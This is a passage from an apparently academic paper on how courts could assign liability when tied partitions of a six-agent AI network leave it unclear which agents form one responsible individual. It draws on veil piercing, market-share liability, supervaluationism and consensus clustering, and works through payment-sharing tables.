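In all these cases, the court knew from the start which persons were involved. Salomon's company appeared in a register. The government named five defendants in *Bestfoods*, and the Court of Justice asked whether particular companies in the Akzo Nobel group acted as one. People may argue about whether to treat two companies together, but they can look up how many companies there are. Boundary detection has to produce the list of agents itself, and in the ring it produces a list of five.

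Registration also gives the law a default. If the evidence for piercing the veil is weak or evenly balanced, the registered boundary stands. EU competition law reverses the default for a wholly owned subsidiary, treating it and its parent as one undertaking unless the parent offers evidence to the contrary. Tied partitions have no default. A court that required convincing evidence before departing from (12)(34)(56) would first have to explain why it started there and not with (23)(45)(61).

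The evidence that justifies a departure also differs. American courts pierce the veil because an owner controlled a company and misused it. The Court of Justice looks for decisive influence, and the judges in *Mersey Docks* asked who controlled the way the driver worked. Boundary detectors measure how components are linked or how well they predict one another, and two components can score highly on either measure without one controlling the other. Agents 1 and 2 might behave similarly because they receive the same invoices. In *Bestfoods*, even complete ownership and shared directors were not enough to make the parent pay. A high score for grouping two vendors' agents is much weaker evidence, and is not by itself a reason to make one vendor pay for the other.

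If agents are counted by who controls them, all the agents inside a single company form one unit, because the operator controls them all. This is sensible when a customer wants compensation from the operator, but it doesn't help an auditor identify which agent or connection to change.

Company boundaries, unlike detected ones, also determine which assets a creditor can reach, as Hansmann and Kraakman showed. The individual (12) has no assets, so a court that found it liable would have nothing to collect unless someone had given it property, as some proposals for companies run by AI would allow. In this respect a detected individual is more like an undertaking in EU law, which can break a rule but needs a legal person to pay the fine. In an AI organization, investigators could likewise use a detected group to describe what went wrong, and a court could order the companies behind the group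 to pay.

Delaware's condition on series LLCs transfers more easily. A company that wants separate liability for its series has to keep separate records. If an operator wants two agents to count separately, a court could likewise require it to show that it kept their memories, permissions and logs apart before the harm occurred. This would put the burden on the party best able to keep the records and give it a reason to keep them well, though it would not reveal the true boundary between the agents.

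Veil piercing, finally, suggests a response to an operator that rearranges its agents to owe less. An operator can split one approver into five in a few minutes, which under some voting rules reduces the approver's share of the blame. A court could ignore the split if messages or timing showed that the operator made it to reduce its liability, much as English judges disregard a company that someone uses to evade a duty. Reduced liability alone would not be enough evidence, because operators also add approvers for good reasons, such as speed or a second opinion, and *Salomon* let a man arrange his business so that he would owe less if it failed.

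## Spreading responsibility over all the tied partitions

A court faced with the five tied partitions of the six-agent ring could work out what each vendor would owe under every partition and charge each vendor the average, instead of choosing one partition. Each vendor would then owe a definite amount even though boundary detection does not produce a definite list of agents. The rule combines ideas from philosophers of vagueness, who evaluate a claim under every acceptable way of making it precise, and from some courts, which have divided a loss among companies by market share when nobody could tell whose product caused it.

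### Working out the average

The calculation needs a rule for dividing the loss under any one partition, and a weight for each partition. If sᵢ(P) is agent i's share of the loss under partition P, and w(P) is that partition's weight, then:

agent i's share = sum over the tied partitions of w(P) × sᵢ(P)

The weights add up to 1. With five tied partitions, the obvious choice is 1/5 each.

In the ring, agent 1 learned that an account was fraudulent and agent 2 released $600,000 to it. Suppose every individual that contains agent 1 or agent 2 bears an equal part of the loss, and its members split that part equally. (A court could use Shapley shares instead.) The agents own nothing, so their vendors pay what they owe. Under (12)(34)(56), the individual (12) bears the whole loss, so agents 1 and 2 owe $300,000 each. Under (23)(45)(61), the individuals (23) and (61) bear $300,000 each, so agents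 1, 2, 3 and 6 owe $150,000 each. Under (234)(561), both individuals bear $300,000, so all six agents owe $100,000 each.

| Partition | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 | Agent 5 | Agent 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12)(34)(56) | $300,000 | $300,000 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| (23)(45)(61) | $150,000 | $150,000 | $150,000 | $0 | $0 | $150,000 |
| (123)(456) | $200,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
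| (234)(561) | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| (345)(612) | $200,000 | $200,000 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $200,000 |
| Average | $190,000 | $190,000 | $90,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 | $90,000 |
| Share of the loss | 19/60 | 19/60 | 9/60 | 2/60 | 2/60 | 9/60 |

Vendors 3 and 6 each have an agent that merely works next to one of the two agents involved. Under the average, they owe the same amount, which avoids one kind of arbitrariness. If a court picked (123)(456) instead, vendor 3 would owe $200,000 and vendor 6 nothing.

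### Courts that divided a loss without knowing who caused it

The classic American case is *Summers v. Tice* (1948). Two hunters shooting at a quail carelessly fired toward a companion 75 yards away. A shot hit him in the eye, and nobody could tell whose gun it came from. The California Supreme Court held both hunters liable unless one could prove that he had not fired the shot, a rule lawyers call alternative liability. As Justice Mosk summarized the court's reasoning in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), both hunters had been negligent, and the victim might otherwise get nothing from either.

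The hunters were also jointly and severally liable, which means the victim could collect the whole sum from either of them. If one hunter had no money, the other had to pay everything.

*Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980) concerned DES, a drug that doctors prescribed to prevent miscarriages. It could cause cancer in the patients' daughters, but only many years later, when it was often impossible to find out who had made a particular mother's pills. About 200 companies had made DES, and only five were parties to the appeal. Mosk accepted that the court could not simply apply the rule for the two hunters, because there was a substantial chance that none of the five had made the pills. The court instead adopted market-share liability, under which each producer pays in proportion to its share of the market. The same court decided in *Brown v. Superior Court* (1988) that a company owes only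 its own share, so a victim who cannot sue every producer recovers less than the whole loss.

English courts faced a similar problem with mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos. In the House of Lords case *Gregg v Scott* (2005), Lord Hoffmann described an earlier case, *Fairchild*, in which a worker had breathed in asbestos while working for more than one employer. A single fiber had probably caused the disease, and the worker could not prove which employer it came from. The judges created a special rule that made an employer liable for increasing the risk. In *Barker v Corus* (2006), the House of Lords held that each employer owed damages only in proportion to the risk it had created. Parliament reversed that result for mesothelioma within months, so a victim can again recover full damages from one employer.

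In 2019, a Brazilian judge had to decide which of two identical twins should support a nine-year-old girl. According to the Star-Advertiser's *Who's the daddy?*, both men's DNA tests came back positive, the mother did not know which of them she had slept with, and neither man would say. The judge found that they had acted in bad faith and ordered each to pay child support. Criminal courts are less willing to do this. *Of Sinners & Scapegoats* (2023) describes a 1999 American case in which DNA evidence pointed to identical twins, both denied the crime, and neither was convicted.

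The averaged bill for the ring most resembles market-share liability, with shares of the partitions in place of shares of the market. A court could impose joint and several liability, but then the victim could collect all $600,000 from vendor 5, whose average share is $20,000. Vendor 5 would have to recover the rest from the other vendors and would bear the loss if they could not pay. Making each vendor liable only for its own share is easier to defend, although the victim would not be fully compensated if a vendor were insolvent.

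Making a group pay for harm has drawbacks even when one of its members certainly did it. In *The Case Against Collective Liability*, Dillbary (2021) argues that it encourages people who know the culprit's identity to keep quiet, lie or conspire to lie. Dillbary thinks some of these faults can be remedied and proposes a way to avoid the identification problem altogether.

### Unknown facts and missing facts

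In these cases, everyone knew who the possible wrongdoers were, but a fact about what had happened was hidden, either which gun fired the shot or which twin was the girl's father. In the ring, everything that happened is known, but there may be no fact about whether agents 1 and 2 are parts of one individual.

Lord Hoffmann argued in *Gregg* that the law treats doubt about causes as ignorance. He discussed a boy who fell out of a tree and broke his hip, an injury that a hospital failed to diagnose for five days. The trial judge found a 25% chance that prompt treatment would have saved the joint, and awarded damages for the loss of that chance. The House of Lords reversed the award because either enough blood vessels had survived the fall or they had not, and the boy had to prove that they probably had. Hoffmann concluded that every such event has a definite cause, and that "what we lack is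 knowledge". When the cause can't be established, the burden of proof determines who loses.

Civil courts normally ask whether a claim is more likely than not to be true. Agents 1 and 2 belong to the same individual in three of the five partitions, but this satisfies that standard only if 3/5 is a probability. If the ring has a real boundary that modularity cannot detect, and there is some reason to think the five partitions equally likely, 3/5 might be a fair estimate of the chance that both agents fall on the same side of it. If there is no such boundary, 3/5 is only the proportion of equally good descriptions that put the two agents together, and there is nothing for further evidence to confirm or refute.

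The philosopher J. Robert G. Williams has studied how to act when the facts run out in this way. Williams (2014), in *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, borrows a thought experiment in which a person called Alpha enters a machine and a person called Omega comes out. The machine changes its occupant so much that it is indeterminate whether Alpha and Omega are the same person. Alpha, who is entirely selfish, can either give up some money now to make Omega rich, or spend it on a party. Williams assigns these values to the outcomes:

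| Choice | If Alpha is Omega | If Alpha is not Omega |
|---|---|---|
| Invest for Omega | +100 | −100 |
| Have the party | +10 | −90 |

If the machine instead had a 50% chance of destroying Alpha and building someone new, Alpha could calculate the average value of each choice. Investing would average 0 and the party −40, so Alpha should invest. It is not clear that Alpha can use the same method in the original case, because which column is correct is not a matter of chance.

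Williams calls each acceptable way of settling an indeterminate matter a sharpening. One can define a claim's degree of truth as the fraction of sharpenings on which it is true, so "agents 1 and 2 are parts of one individual" would be true to degree 3/5. Williams develops a model in which this fraction gives the odds at which a person should act on one sharpening or another. Alpha picks a sharpening arbitrarily, at those odds, and makes the best choice under it. Alpha's later choices must then fit the earlier one, since Alpha would otherwise risk investing and then canceling at a loss.

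This model rules out compromise. Suppose it is indeterminate whether a patient is alive or dead, and a doctor can give an excellent but expensive treatment, a mediocre but cheap one, or none. If the doctor merely did not know whether the patient was alive, the cheap treatment might be a sensible hedge. But here the expensive treatment is best on the sharpening where the patient is alive, and giving none is best on the sharpening where the patient is dead. The cheap treatment is best on neither, so the model rules it out.

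Averaging would make vendor 3 owe $90,000, although it owes nothing, $100,000, $150,000 or $200,000 depending on the partition. On Williams's model, a court should adopt one partition and keep to it. If it treated agents 1 and 2 as one individual when deciding what their vendors owed, it could not treat them as two in a later dispute with an insurer. Williams suggests that indeterminacy in law is very well suited to a version of the model in which people really make up their minds, though on arbitrary grounds.

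A judge would find this advice awkward to follow. If the five partitions had equal odds, vendor 3's expected bill would still be $90,000, but its actual bill would depend on an arbitrary choice, and courts are supposed to give reasons. Flipping a coin would not help, because the model also rules that out. On each sharpening, one of the definite choices is better than the coin.

Supporters of averaging have two replies. They can reject the model, which Williams develops in detail without claiming to prove that it is the right response. Or they can argue that truth really comes in degrees. Williams allows that someone could consistently invest for Omega whenever the reward is large enough, but thinks this would require either a hidden fact or a theory on which truth really comes in degrees. A court that accepted such a theory could therefore defend charging by degree. *Indeterminate Oughts*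 surveys three kinds of approach to cases where it is indeterminate what one ought to do, and Williams considers it too early to know which is correct.

The better reply is that a court's aims need not resemble Alpha's. Alpha cares only about Alpha, so the right choice for Alpha depends entirely on the indeterminate question. A court may instead want to compensate a victim and spread the cost predictably, and those aims do not depend on whether agents 1 and 2 form one individual. If averaging serves those aims best, it does so under every partition, so it would also be recommended under Williams's model. The averaged bill is more plausible as a way to share a cost than as a finding about who deserves blame.

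### The choice of weights

Even as a way to share a cost, averaging requires weights, and the tie does not determine them. Giving each partition 1/5 puts 2/5 of the total weight on pairs and 3/5 on triples, only because a ring of six can be cut into pairs in two ways and into triples in three. One could instead regard pairs and triples as two rival answers to how many individuals there are, and give each answer half the weight. Each partition into pairs then has a weight of 1/4, and each partition into triples has 1/6. The weight of the partitions that put agents 1 and 2 together becomes:

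1/4 + 1/6 + 1/6 = 7/12

The ring's symmetry is a good reason to give equal weight to partitions that are rotations of each other. But it doesn't help determine the relative weights of partitions into pairs and partitions into triples, because no rotation turns one into the other.

The first version of the bill changes little. Vendors 1 and 2 would owe about $195,800 each instead of $190,000, vendors 3 and 6 would owe $87,500, and vendors 4 and 5 about $16,700. The weights matter more if a claim succeeds only when a single individual both knew about the fraud and released the payment. A court could then award damages in proportion to the weight of the partitions on which the claim succeeds, or award everything if that weight is above 1/2 and nothing otherwise:

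| Weights | Agents 1 and 2 together | Proportionate award | All-or-nothing award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all five partitions | 3/5 | $360,000 | $600,000 |
| Half for pairs, half for triples | 7/12 | $350,000 | $600,000 |
| Only the pairs | 1/2 | $300,000 | $0 |
| Only the triples | 2/3 | $400,000 | $600,000 |

The last two rows could realistically occur, because a slight change to the modularity formula leaves only the pairs or only the triples in the tie. Under the all-or-nothing rule, a technical setting that no one can justify from the logs could cost the victim $600,000. Under the proportionate rule, that setting would change the award by at most $100,000.

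Lord Nicholls made a similar complaint in *Gregg* about the all-or-nothing rule. A doctor's negligence had reduced a patient's chance of surviving ten years from 42% to 25%. The patient received nothing because he would probably not have survived that long even with prompt treatment. Nicholls pointed out that a patient whose chance of recovery falls from 60% to 40% can obtain compensation, but one whose chance falls from 40% to zero cannot. He would have awarded damages for the lost chance, but he was in the minority. He also warned courts against giving such percentages "a spurious degree of precision", and that warning applies even more strongly to percentages obtained by counting partitions.

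The shares in *Sindell* were better justified, because a company that sold a tenth of the DES probably caused about a tenth of the injuries. Over many lawsuits, its payments would roughly match the harm it had done. No long run of cases would show that agents 1 and 2 are one individual three-fifths of the time. Williams's model also takes its weighting of the sharpenings as an input, and Williams notes that a different weighting would change its predictions.

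A court must also decide how to treat near ties. It could average only the partitions with exactly the top score, or include all those within, say, 1% of it. Noise in real logs makes some tolerance necessary, but a wider tolerance admits more partitions and could change everyone's share. Legislators or the parties to a contract could make the bill predictable by fixing the tolerance and the weights in advance, though these values would be conventions, like a speed limit.

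### Charging vendors whose agents did nothing wrong

Vendors 4 and 5 have the strongest grounds for complaint. Their agents did not learn of the fraud, release the payment or exchange any work with the agents that did. Each vendor owes $20,000 only because one partition groups agent 4 with agent 2 and agent 5 with agent 1.

Even market-share liability drew a similar objection. Justice Richardson dissented in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* because victims could collect substantial damages without proof that any defendant had probably caused their injuries. He added that the companies were no more able to disprove causation than the victims were to prove it. Yet all of those companies had allegedly sold a dangerous drug without proper tests or warnings, and both hunters in *Summers* had fired carelessly. In each case, every defendant was accused of wrongdoing, and it was uncertain whose wrongdoing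 had hurt the victim.

Vendor 4 can also prove that it played no part, which most of the drug companies could not do. One of the original defendants in *Sindell* left the case after showing that it began making DES only after the plaintiff was born. The ring's logs would be equally good evidence that agent 4 played no part. A court that followed *Sindell* closely would dismiss the claim against vendor 4 before calculating any shares.

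One could repair the rule by charging only those members of an individual that took part in the events. Under (12)(34)(56), agents 1 and 2 would then owe $300,000 each, as before. Under (23)(45)(61), agent 2 would owe all of (23)'s share and agent 1 all of (61)'s share, which is again $300,000 each. The other three partitions give the same result. Vendors 3 to 6 would owe nothing, but averaging would be pointless because every partition would give the same bills. The averaging rule gives a distinctive answer only because it charges some agents that took no part in the events for being grouped with agents that did.

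That can be reasonable if belonging to a group involves real control or a duty. If agent 3 had to review agent 2's payments, vendor 3 would bear some responsibility. But the reason to charge vendor 3 would be that duty, which would hold under every partition.

### Compensation, insurance and deterrence

A defender of averaging might reply that compensation does not have to follow blame. *The Death of Causation* (Gifford, 2006) describes how lawsuits over products such as cigarettes and asbestos changed American liability law within a generation, even though victims often could not identify the manufacturer that had harmed them. If all six vendors profit from the payment system, it may be fairer for them to share its losses than to leave a victim with nothing.

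This argument is strongest for an outsider, such as a pensioner whose savings the agents sent to a fraudster. It is weaker in the six-agent example, where the company that lost the money also chose the vendors and connected their agents. It also doesn't explain why the shares should depend on partitions, since the pensioner would be just as well compensated if each vendor paid a sixth.

The insurance argument is better, provided the vendors agree to the scheme in advance. Before anyone picks a partition, vendor 3 could face a bill of anywhere from $0 to $200,000. Averaging replaces this with a fixed $90,000, which is easier to insure. Vendor 5 would have little reason to call its $20,000 bill unfair if it had joined a pool that would also help pay when its own agent failed. But if frauds are equally likely to occur at any point in the ring, each vendor's average bill over many frauds of this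 size is $100,000, one-sixth of the loss. A pool could get the same long-run result by dividing every loss equally, without a boundary detector or any argument about weights.

Averaging might still be preferable to equal division if it gave vendors better reasons to prevent harm. It charges vendors 3 and 6, whose agents work directly with agents 1 and 2, more than vendors 4 and 5. Vendors 3 and 6 might respond by having their agents watch for unusual payments or forward warnings. Vendors 4 and 5 have less to gain from such checks because their agents do not deal directly with agents 1 and 2.

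However, the same rule weakens the incentives of the vendors closest to the failure. Suppose vendor 2 could have bought a $200,000 check that was certain to stop this payment. The check would have been worth buying, since the loss was $600,000. Vendor 2 would buy it if it faced a bill of $300,000, but not if it faced an averaged bill of $190,000, because the check would cost more than the bill.

If the law ever imposed sanctions on AI agents themselves, averaging could also lead it to punish the wrong agents. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, and a legal system that blames Anna for whatever either twin does. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty. If instead both twins are satisfied as long as one gets what she wants, the law has to punish both. Arbel and colleagues conclude that sanctions work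 only if they follow the structure of the agents' goals. Modularity measures how agents are linked, and two agents that exchange work every day may have quite different goals. Averaging over five partitions based on links does not correct for that.

Dillbary's worry about silence also applies here. If (12)(34)(56) were the only best partition, vendor 2 would owe $300,000, so the tie saves it $110,000. If the partitions appear to tie only because the auditor's logs are incomplete, and vendor 2 has records that would put (12)(34)(56) ahead, averaging gives vendor 2 a reason to withhold those records.

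## Holding responsible only what every partition agrees on

Under averaging, vendor 4 pays $20,000 because one of the five partitions groups its agent with agent 2. A more cautious court could ignore any finding that depends on the choice of partition. It would assert a claim about responsibility if the claim were true under every tied partition, deny it if it were false under every one, and otherwise do neither.

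### Vague words and robust results

The rule comes from the philosophy of vagueness. Fine (1975), in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, argues that a vague sentence is true if it is true for every acceptable way of making its words completely precise, and false if it is false for every one. No exact number of hairs separates bald people from the rest, but someone with no hair is bald wherever one draws the line. If someone has thin hair, "this person is bald" may be neither true nor false.

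Two claims can be connected even when neither is true or false. Suppose a blob of paint is on the border between pink and red, so that neither "the blob is pink" nor "the blob is red" is true or false. Every acceptable boundary between the colors puts the blob on exactly one side, so "the blob is pink or red" is true and "the blob is pink and red" is false.

Lewis (1999), in *Many, but almost one*, uses the same method to count things. A cat called Tibbles is shedding, and 1,000 of its hairs are so loose that it is unclear whether they are still part of the cat. At least 1,001 slightly different collections therefore have an equal claim to be the cat, yet there seems to be only one cat on the mat. Lewis replies that "cat" applies to exactly one of these collections under every acceptable interpretation of the word. "There is one cat on the mat" is therefore true under every acceptable interpretation,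 or super-true, although no particular collection is the cat under all these interpretations. Lewis compares this to owing someone a horse without owing any particular horse.

Scientists value agreement for a different reason. The biologist Richard Levins argued in 1966 that when models that simplify nature in different ways give the same result, the result probably does not come from any one model's simplifications. The philosopher William Wimsatt later warned that such agreement means little if the models share their assumptions. The five tied partitions all come from one score, so their agreement is weak evidence that a claim does not depend on that score. A claim would have better support if it also held under the measures of Krakauer and colleagues and the soap-bubble test of Biehl and colleagues.

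Nobody appears to have applied the agreement rule to rival partitions of AI agents. The closest work is Audita, the auditing system that identifies parties by their signing keys. When messages are missing from a log, Du and Chen consider every way of filling the gaps that fits the surviving evidence, and report the range of degrees of responsibility that results. Suppose X sent a command that was enough to cause a harm, and the log refers to a missing command from Y. If Y also sent a sufficient command, X's degree is 1/2, and if not, it is 1. Audita would report a range of 1/2 to 1 for X and 0 to 1/2 for Y. The lower end of each range holds whatever the missing message turns out to be. Finding that message would narrow the ranges, but even a complete log would not reduce the number of tied partitions.

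### What the five partitions agree on

To apply the rule to the six-agent example, suppose again that an individual is responsible if it contains agent 1, which learned of the fraud, or agent 2, which released the payment.

| Claim | Partitions under which it is true | What the court says |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 belongs to a responsible individual | 5 | True |
| Agent 2 belongs to a responsible individual | 5 | True |
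| Agent 3 belongs to a responsible individual | 3 | Nothing |
| Agent 6 belongs to a responsible individual | 3 | Nothing |
| Agent 4 belongs to a responsible individual | 1 | Nothing |
| Agent 5 belongs to a responsible individual | 1 | Nothing |
| Agents 1 and 4 belong to the same individual | 0 | False |
| Some individual both knew and paid | 3 | Nothing |
| Some individual released the payment | 5 | True |

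The claims about agents 1 and 2 would be true under any partition, because the rule makes every individual that contains either of them responsible. The log and the attribution rule support these claims, and the detector adds nothing. The detector did find that agents 1 and 4 are separate.

The last claim resembles Lewis's horse. Under every partition, some individual released the payment, but it is a different individual each time, and agent 2 is the only member they all share. One could call agent 2 the shared core of the individual that paid.

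*Multiway Alignment of Political Attitudes* (2024) gives a formal version of the shared core for whole partitions. It sorts people by their opinions on several topics and puts two people in the same consensus group only if they are on the same side of every topic. The same procedure divides the ring into six single agents, since no two agents are together under all five partitions. Modularity scores that division far below the tied partitions. The division also doesn't show that the six agents are separate, because the only pairs that all five partitions keep apart are opposite agents, and three of the five put agents 1 and 2 together.

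Agreement across partitions can also set a minimum bill for each vendor, which is the least it owes under any partition. Under the sharing rule used for the averages, vendors 1 and 2 each owe between $100,000 and $300,000, depending on the partition, so their minimum is $100,000 each. Every other vendor owes nothing under at least one partition, so its minimum is zero. The minimum bills total $200,000, although the six vendors together owe $600,000 under every partition.

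A gap of this kind can defeat a claim that ought to succeed. Suppose one insurer covers the company for losses that an individual causes knowingly, and another covers it for losses that an individual causes unknowingly. Under three partitions the first insurer must pay, and under the other two the second must. Neither claim holds under every partition, so the company collects nothing, even though under every partition one of the insurers owes it $600,000. Fine uses pink and red to explain how "one of the insurers must pay" can be true when neither "the first must pay" nor "the second must pay" is. A court could order the insurers to pay jointly, but it would need another rule to divide the bill between them.

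Lewis would also have reservations about using the method here. He treats it as a presumption that context can override, and thinks it is natural only when the rival interpretations do not differ much. For example, it would be odd to defend "I'm going to the bank" by saying that your bank is beside the river, so the sentence is true in either sense of "bank". The candidates for Tibbles differ by a few hairs, whereas (12) and (234) share only one agent out of four.

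The rule works better when the partitions nearly agree. For example, if a fraud checker is linked equally to two payments agents and two refunds agents, the two best partitions differ only in where they put the checker. Both put the payments agents in one group and the refunds agents in another. An auditor could report this and leave only the checker's place open.

### When no agent is responsible under every partition

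In the three-approver example, the shared core can be empty. If a detector's best grouping is a pair and a single agent, then (AB)(C), (BC)(A) and (CA)(B) tie, and no group appears in all three.

Under each of these partitions, the pair's two votes are enough for the payment, so the agent outside the pair has a share of zero. Each agent is outside the pair in one partition, so no agent is responsible under all three. No pair is an individual under all three either. The only group that causes the loss under every partition is ABC, the whole organization.

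This result depends on measuring each agent's share by whether its vote made a difference. Whether C approved a payment that it had a duty to refuse does not depend on the partition, because it concerns C's own instructions and vote. An auditor who kept fault separate from causation, as Audita does, could therefore record three breaches here. A court that also required causation would still have no agent to hold responsible.

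### Whether responsibility should rise to the operator

Requiring every partition to agree tends to place responsibility on the whole organization, because no partition changes who belongs to it. In practice, responsibility usually falls on the company that operates the organization.

Holding responsible only what every partition agrees on is often the right approach to compensation. If one company runs all three approvers, it owes the $300,000 under every partition, and the victim does not have to wait while others argue about pairs. The company also chose how many approvals to require and whether to use three copies of the same model. Because it faces the whole loss, it keeps its incentive to prevent harm, whereas averaging weakened that incentive for vendor 2.

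The answer is less satisfactory when the agents belong to different companies. In the ring, the company that connected the six agents also lost the money. If the vendors pay only the agreed $200,000, the company bears the other $400,000, and a vendor whose agent was at fault may save money because of a tie it did nothing to resolve.

Naming only the organization is not enough for blame or auditing. An auditor's report that ABC caused the loss doesn't show whether to retrain the approvers, replace one with a different model or require a third approval. Thompson's objection to holding only the organization responsible applies here too, since the people who made the relevant decisions could escape responsibility.

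There is also no obvious place to stop enlarging the group. The six agents exchange messages with banks and suppliers, which have agents of their own, and a group that included those too would be even less sensitive to internal boundaries. *Consensus clustering in complex networks* (2012) points out that putting everything into one cluster would be the most stable answer possible, but would be unrelated to the partitions it was supposed to summarize. The operator is a sensible stopping place because it has a legal duty, assets and control over the design, and those reasons would hold even if the partitions did not tie.

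Strict agreement is easier to defend as a limit on punishment. It would be hard to justify punishing someone for knowingly releasing a payment if, on an equally good description of the same events, nobody did. But the rule doesn't establish innocence either, because "no individual knowingly paid" is also false under some partitions. A criminal court can still acquit because the prosecution has the burden of proof. An insurer relying on an exclusion for knowing losses would normally have to prove that the exclusion applies, so it would lose.

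### Measuring how often agents fall together

A less strict rule would count how many partitions support a claim. Network scientists often do this by consensus clustering. *Community detection in network neuroscience* (2020) describes the method. For every pair of components, it records the fraction of partitions that put the two together. It then uses these fractions as link strengths in a new network and searches that network for groups several times. If the runs return different partitions, it calculates new fractions from them and repeats the process until every run gives the same partition.

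In the ring, neighbors are grouped together in 3/5 of the partitions, agents with one other agent between them in 1/5, and opposite agents in none. An auditor can tell from these fractions alone that agents 1 and 4 are separate in every partition, but that the partitions disagree about agents 1 and 2.

The second step is more troublesome. The strengths of all the links in the new network add up to 24/5. If modularity does the grouping again, the scores are:

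three pairs: 3 × (3/5) / (24/5) − 1/3 = 1/24

two triples: 2 × (3/5 + 3/5 + 1/5) / (24/5) − 1/2 = 1/12

The pairs drop out, although they fit the original ring exactly as well as the triples. The three ways of cutting the ring into triples stay tied through every repetition if each comes up equally often. In a limited number of runs, though, one will probably come up slightly more often. The next set of fractions will favor it, and the method will settle on it, so the final answer will look unanimous even though it was selected by chance.

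*Revealing Consensus and Dissensus between Network Partitions* (Peixoto, 2021) explains when combining partitions helps and when it misleads. If the partitions are small variations on one answer, combining them removes the noise and can be more reliable than using any one of them. If they are incompatible, a single summary is misleading in the same way as the average height of a group of toddlers and adults, which may be nobody's height. Peixoto's alternative is to group similar partitions into clusters, then report each cluster and its weight.

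The social network of a real club shows why one might need several answers. A dispute between its administrator and an instructor eventually split the club in two. *Bayesian stochastic blockmodeling* (2017) found three very different explanations of the network, including one with no separate groups. Divisions into more than one group had about half of the total probability. The relationships alone could not rule out any of the three explanations.

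An auditor of the six-agent ring could likewise present the partitions into pairs and the partitions into triples as rival accounts, and state which findings differ between them. A court could use the fraction 3/5 to describe how contested the grouping of agents 1 and 2 is. If it then multiplied the loss by that fraction, it would be averaging again and would need to justify the weights.

### Disturbing one agent to see what else changes

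Another way to grade individuality is to change the threshold for counting two things as one and see how far it can move before a boundary disappears. *Individuality from information and intervention* (Doubrovinski, 2026) develops this idea for cellular automata, grids of cells that change step by step according to a fixed rule. Claude Opus 5.5 formulated the definitions, proved the results and wrote the text under Doubrovinski's direction.

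The method follows regions of the grid through time. A series of regions counts as a lineage if it meets two conditions. First, each region's contents, with at most k extra bits, must determine the next region's contents, and the reverse. Second, an observer who examines a later region must be able to work out, again with at most k extra bits, how someone disturbed an earlier one. Two lineages belong to the same individual if disturbances can pass between them in this sense, either directly or through other lineages.

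The number of individuals may depend on k. A split into separate individuals is marginal if it appears at only a few values of k, and robust if it appears over a wide range. Doubrovinski calls the extent of that range the split's persistence and treats it as a degree of individuality.

In the main example, a cell switches on if an odd number of its four neighbors were on, and otherwise switches off. A square pattern with sides of q cells sends its information outward in four directions. By step q, the four traveling regions are separate individuals, and they stay separate over a range of about q² bits. For a 100-by-100 pattern, that is about 10,000 bits, all the information the original square could hold.

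At certain steps, the four regions contain exact copies of the original pattern. We can't tell the copies apart by any measure of their contents, but we can by intervening, because altering one changes only that copy's future.

Records of an undisturbed run may not be enough to establish this. Doubrovinski describes two systems that each contain two copies of a pattern and produce identical records. In the first system, nothing ever moves. In the other, every cell has a second layer whose contents travel to the right, but that layer stays empty throughout the run. Only a disturbance reveals that the first copy in this system can affect the second. An auditor who has only the logs of two identical AI agents could face the same difficulty, since an unused connection between them leaves no trace.

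To try the method on AI agents, an investigator could rerun them with different information in agent 1's memory and see what changes in agent 2. Suppose the investigator can vary 1,000 bits of that memory, and only ten of them can be recovered from agent 2's later behavior. Recovering the whole change would take another 990 bits, so the agents count as separate at thresholds up to about 990. If 900 bits could be recovered from agent 2's behavior, the agents would count as separate only up to about 100, and the case for treating them as two individuals would be much weaker.

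The same approach would remove the tie in the ring. If disturbances pass equally well across all six links, none of them pass below some threshold, and there are six individuals. Above it, they all pass, and the whole ring counts as one individual because disturbances can travel through intermediaries. Pairs and triples never appear. The uncertainty is now about the threshold, and a court would still have to decide how wide a range is enough.

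Nobody has yet tested this on AI agents, and it would be harder with them than with cellular automata, which always produce the same result from the same starting point. Du and Chen report that language models can do so only if the model, random seeds and tools are fixed and the server handles one run at a time, because processing several together changes how numbers are rounded. If an outside company hosts the model, repeated runs give only a statistical estimate. The method also returns individuals nested inside one another instead of a single list, so it would not by itself identify a responsible party.

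### Who decides which partitions count

Agreement depends heavily on which partitions a court admits. Fine leaves "acceptable" undefined and allows it to be vague, so there may be no exact list of acceptable partitions. In the ring, (1234)(56) scores 1/9, two-thirds of the maximum. If a court's tolerance were wide enough to include it, agents 1 and 4 would no longer be separate under every partition, and the detector's clearest finding would disappear. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that nearly all agents have many plausible boundaries. If that is right, a court that admitted them all might find little agreement except on the events in the log.

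Some further test must therefore exclude some of the partitions. Arbel and colleagues suggest one from the philosophy of personal identity, under which beliefs and desires belong to the same agent if they are disposed to work together to cause action. Agent 1 had no instruction to pass on its warning, so its knowledge was arguably not disposed to affect agent 2's payment. A court could then exclude the three partitions that put those agents together. Under both remaining partitions, no individual knowingly paid. The court could now assert this claim, on which it previously had to stay silent, only because the test for admitting partitions has changed.

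The rule also gives operators a way to avoid responsibility. Adding a partition can remove claims from the agreed list but can never add one, so an operator can escape a finding by creating one more partition that doesn't support it. Suppose the fraud checker worked only with the two payments agents. One partition would have the highest modularity, with the checker in the payments group, and a lapse by the checker would be a lapse by that group. If the operator then links the checker to both refunds agents, a second partition ties with the first, and the two disagree about whether the payments group is responsible. Averaging would at least leave the payments group with half the weight.

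A court could disregard links that an operator added to avoid liability, but it might lack proof of the motive. Audita's treatment of deleted records suggests a safer response. If someone destroys evidence against a party, the lower end of that party's range may fall, but the upper end stays at least as high as the level the evidence had established. The system also reports which messages are missing and who wrote them. A court could similarly report that the payments group may be fully responsible for the lapse, and record that the operator's two new links put this in doubt.

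## Fixing the responsible party by registration and ownership

The operator of the fraud checker added two links, which made it unclear whether the payments group was responsible for a lapse. A company's owners have less room to do this because a public register fixes where the company begins and ends. Some lawyers want to extend this solution to AI. The law would create units, require AIs to act through them, and hold the units and their owners accountable, rather than detect where one agent ends and another begins.

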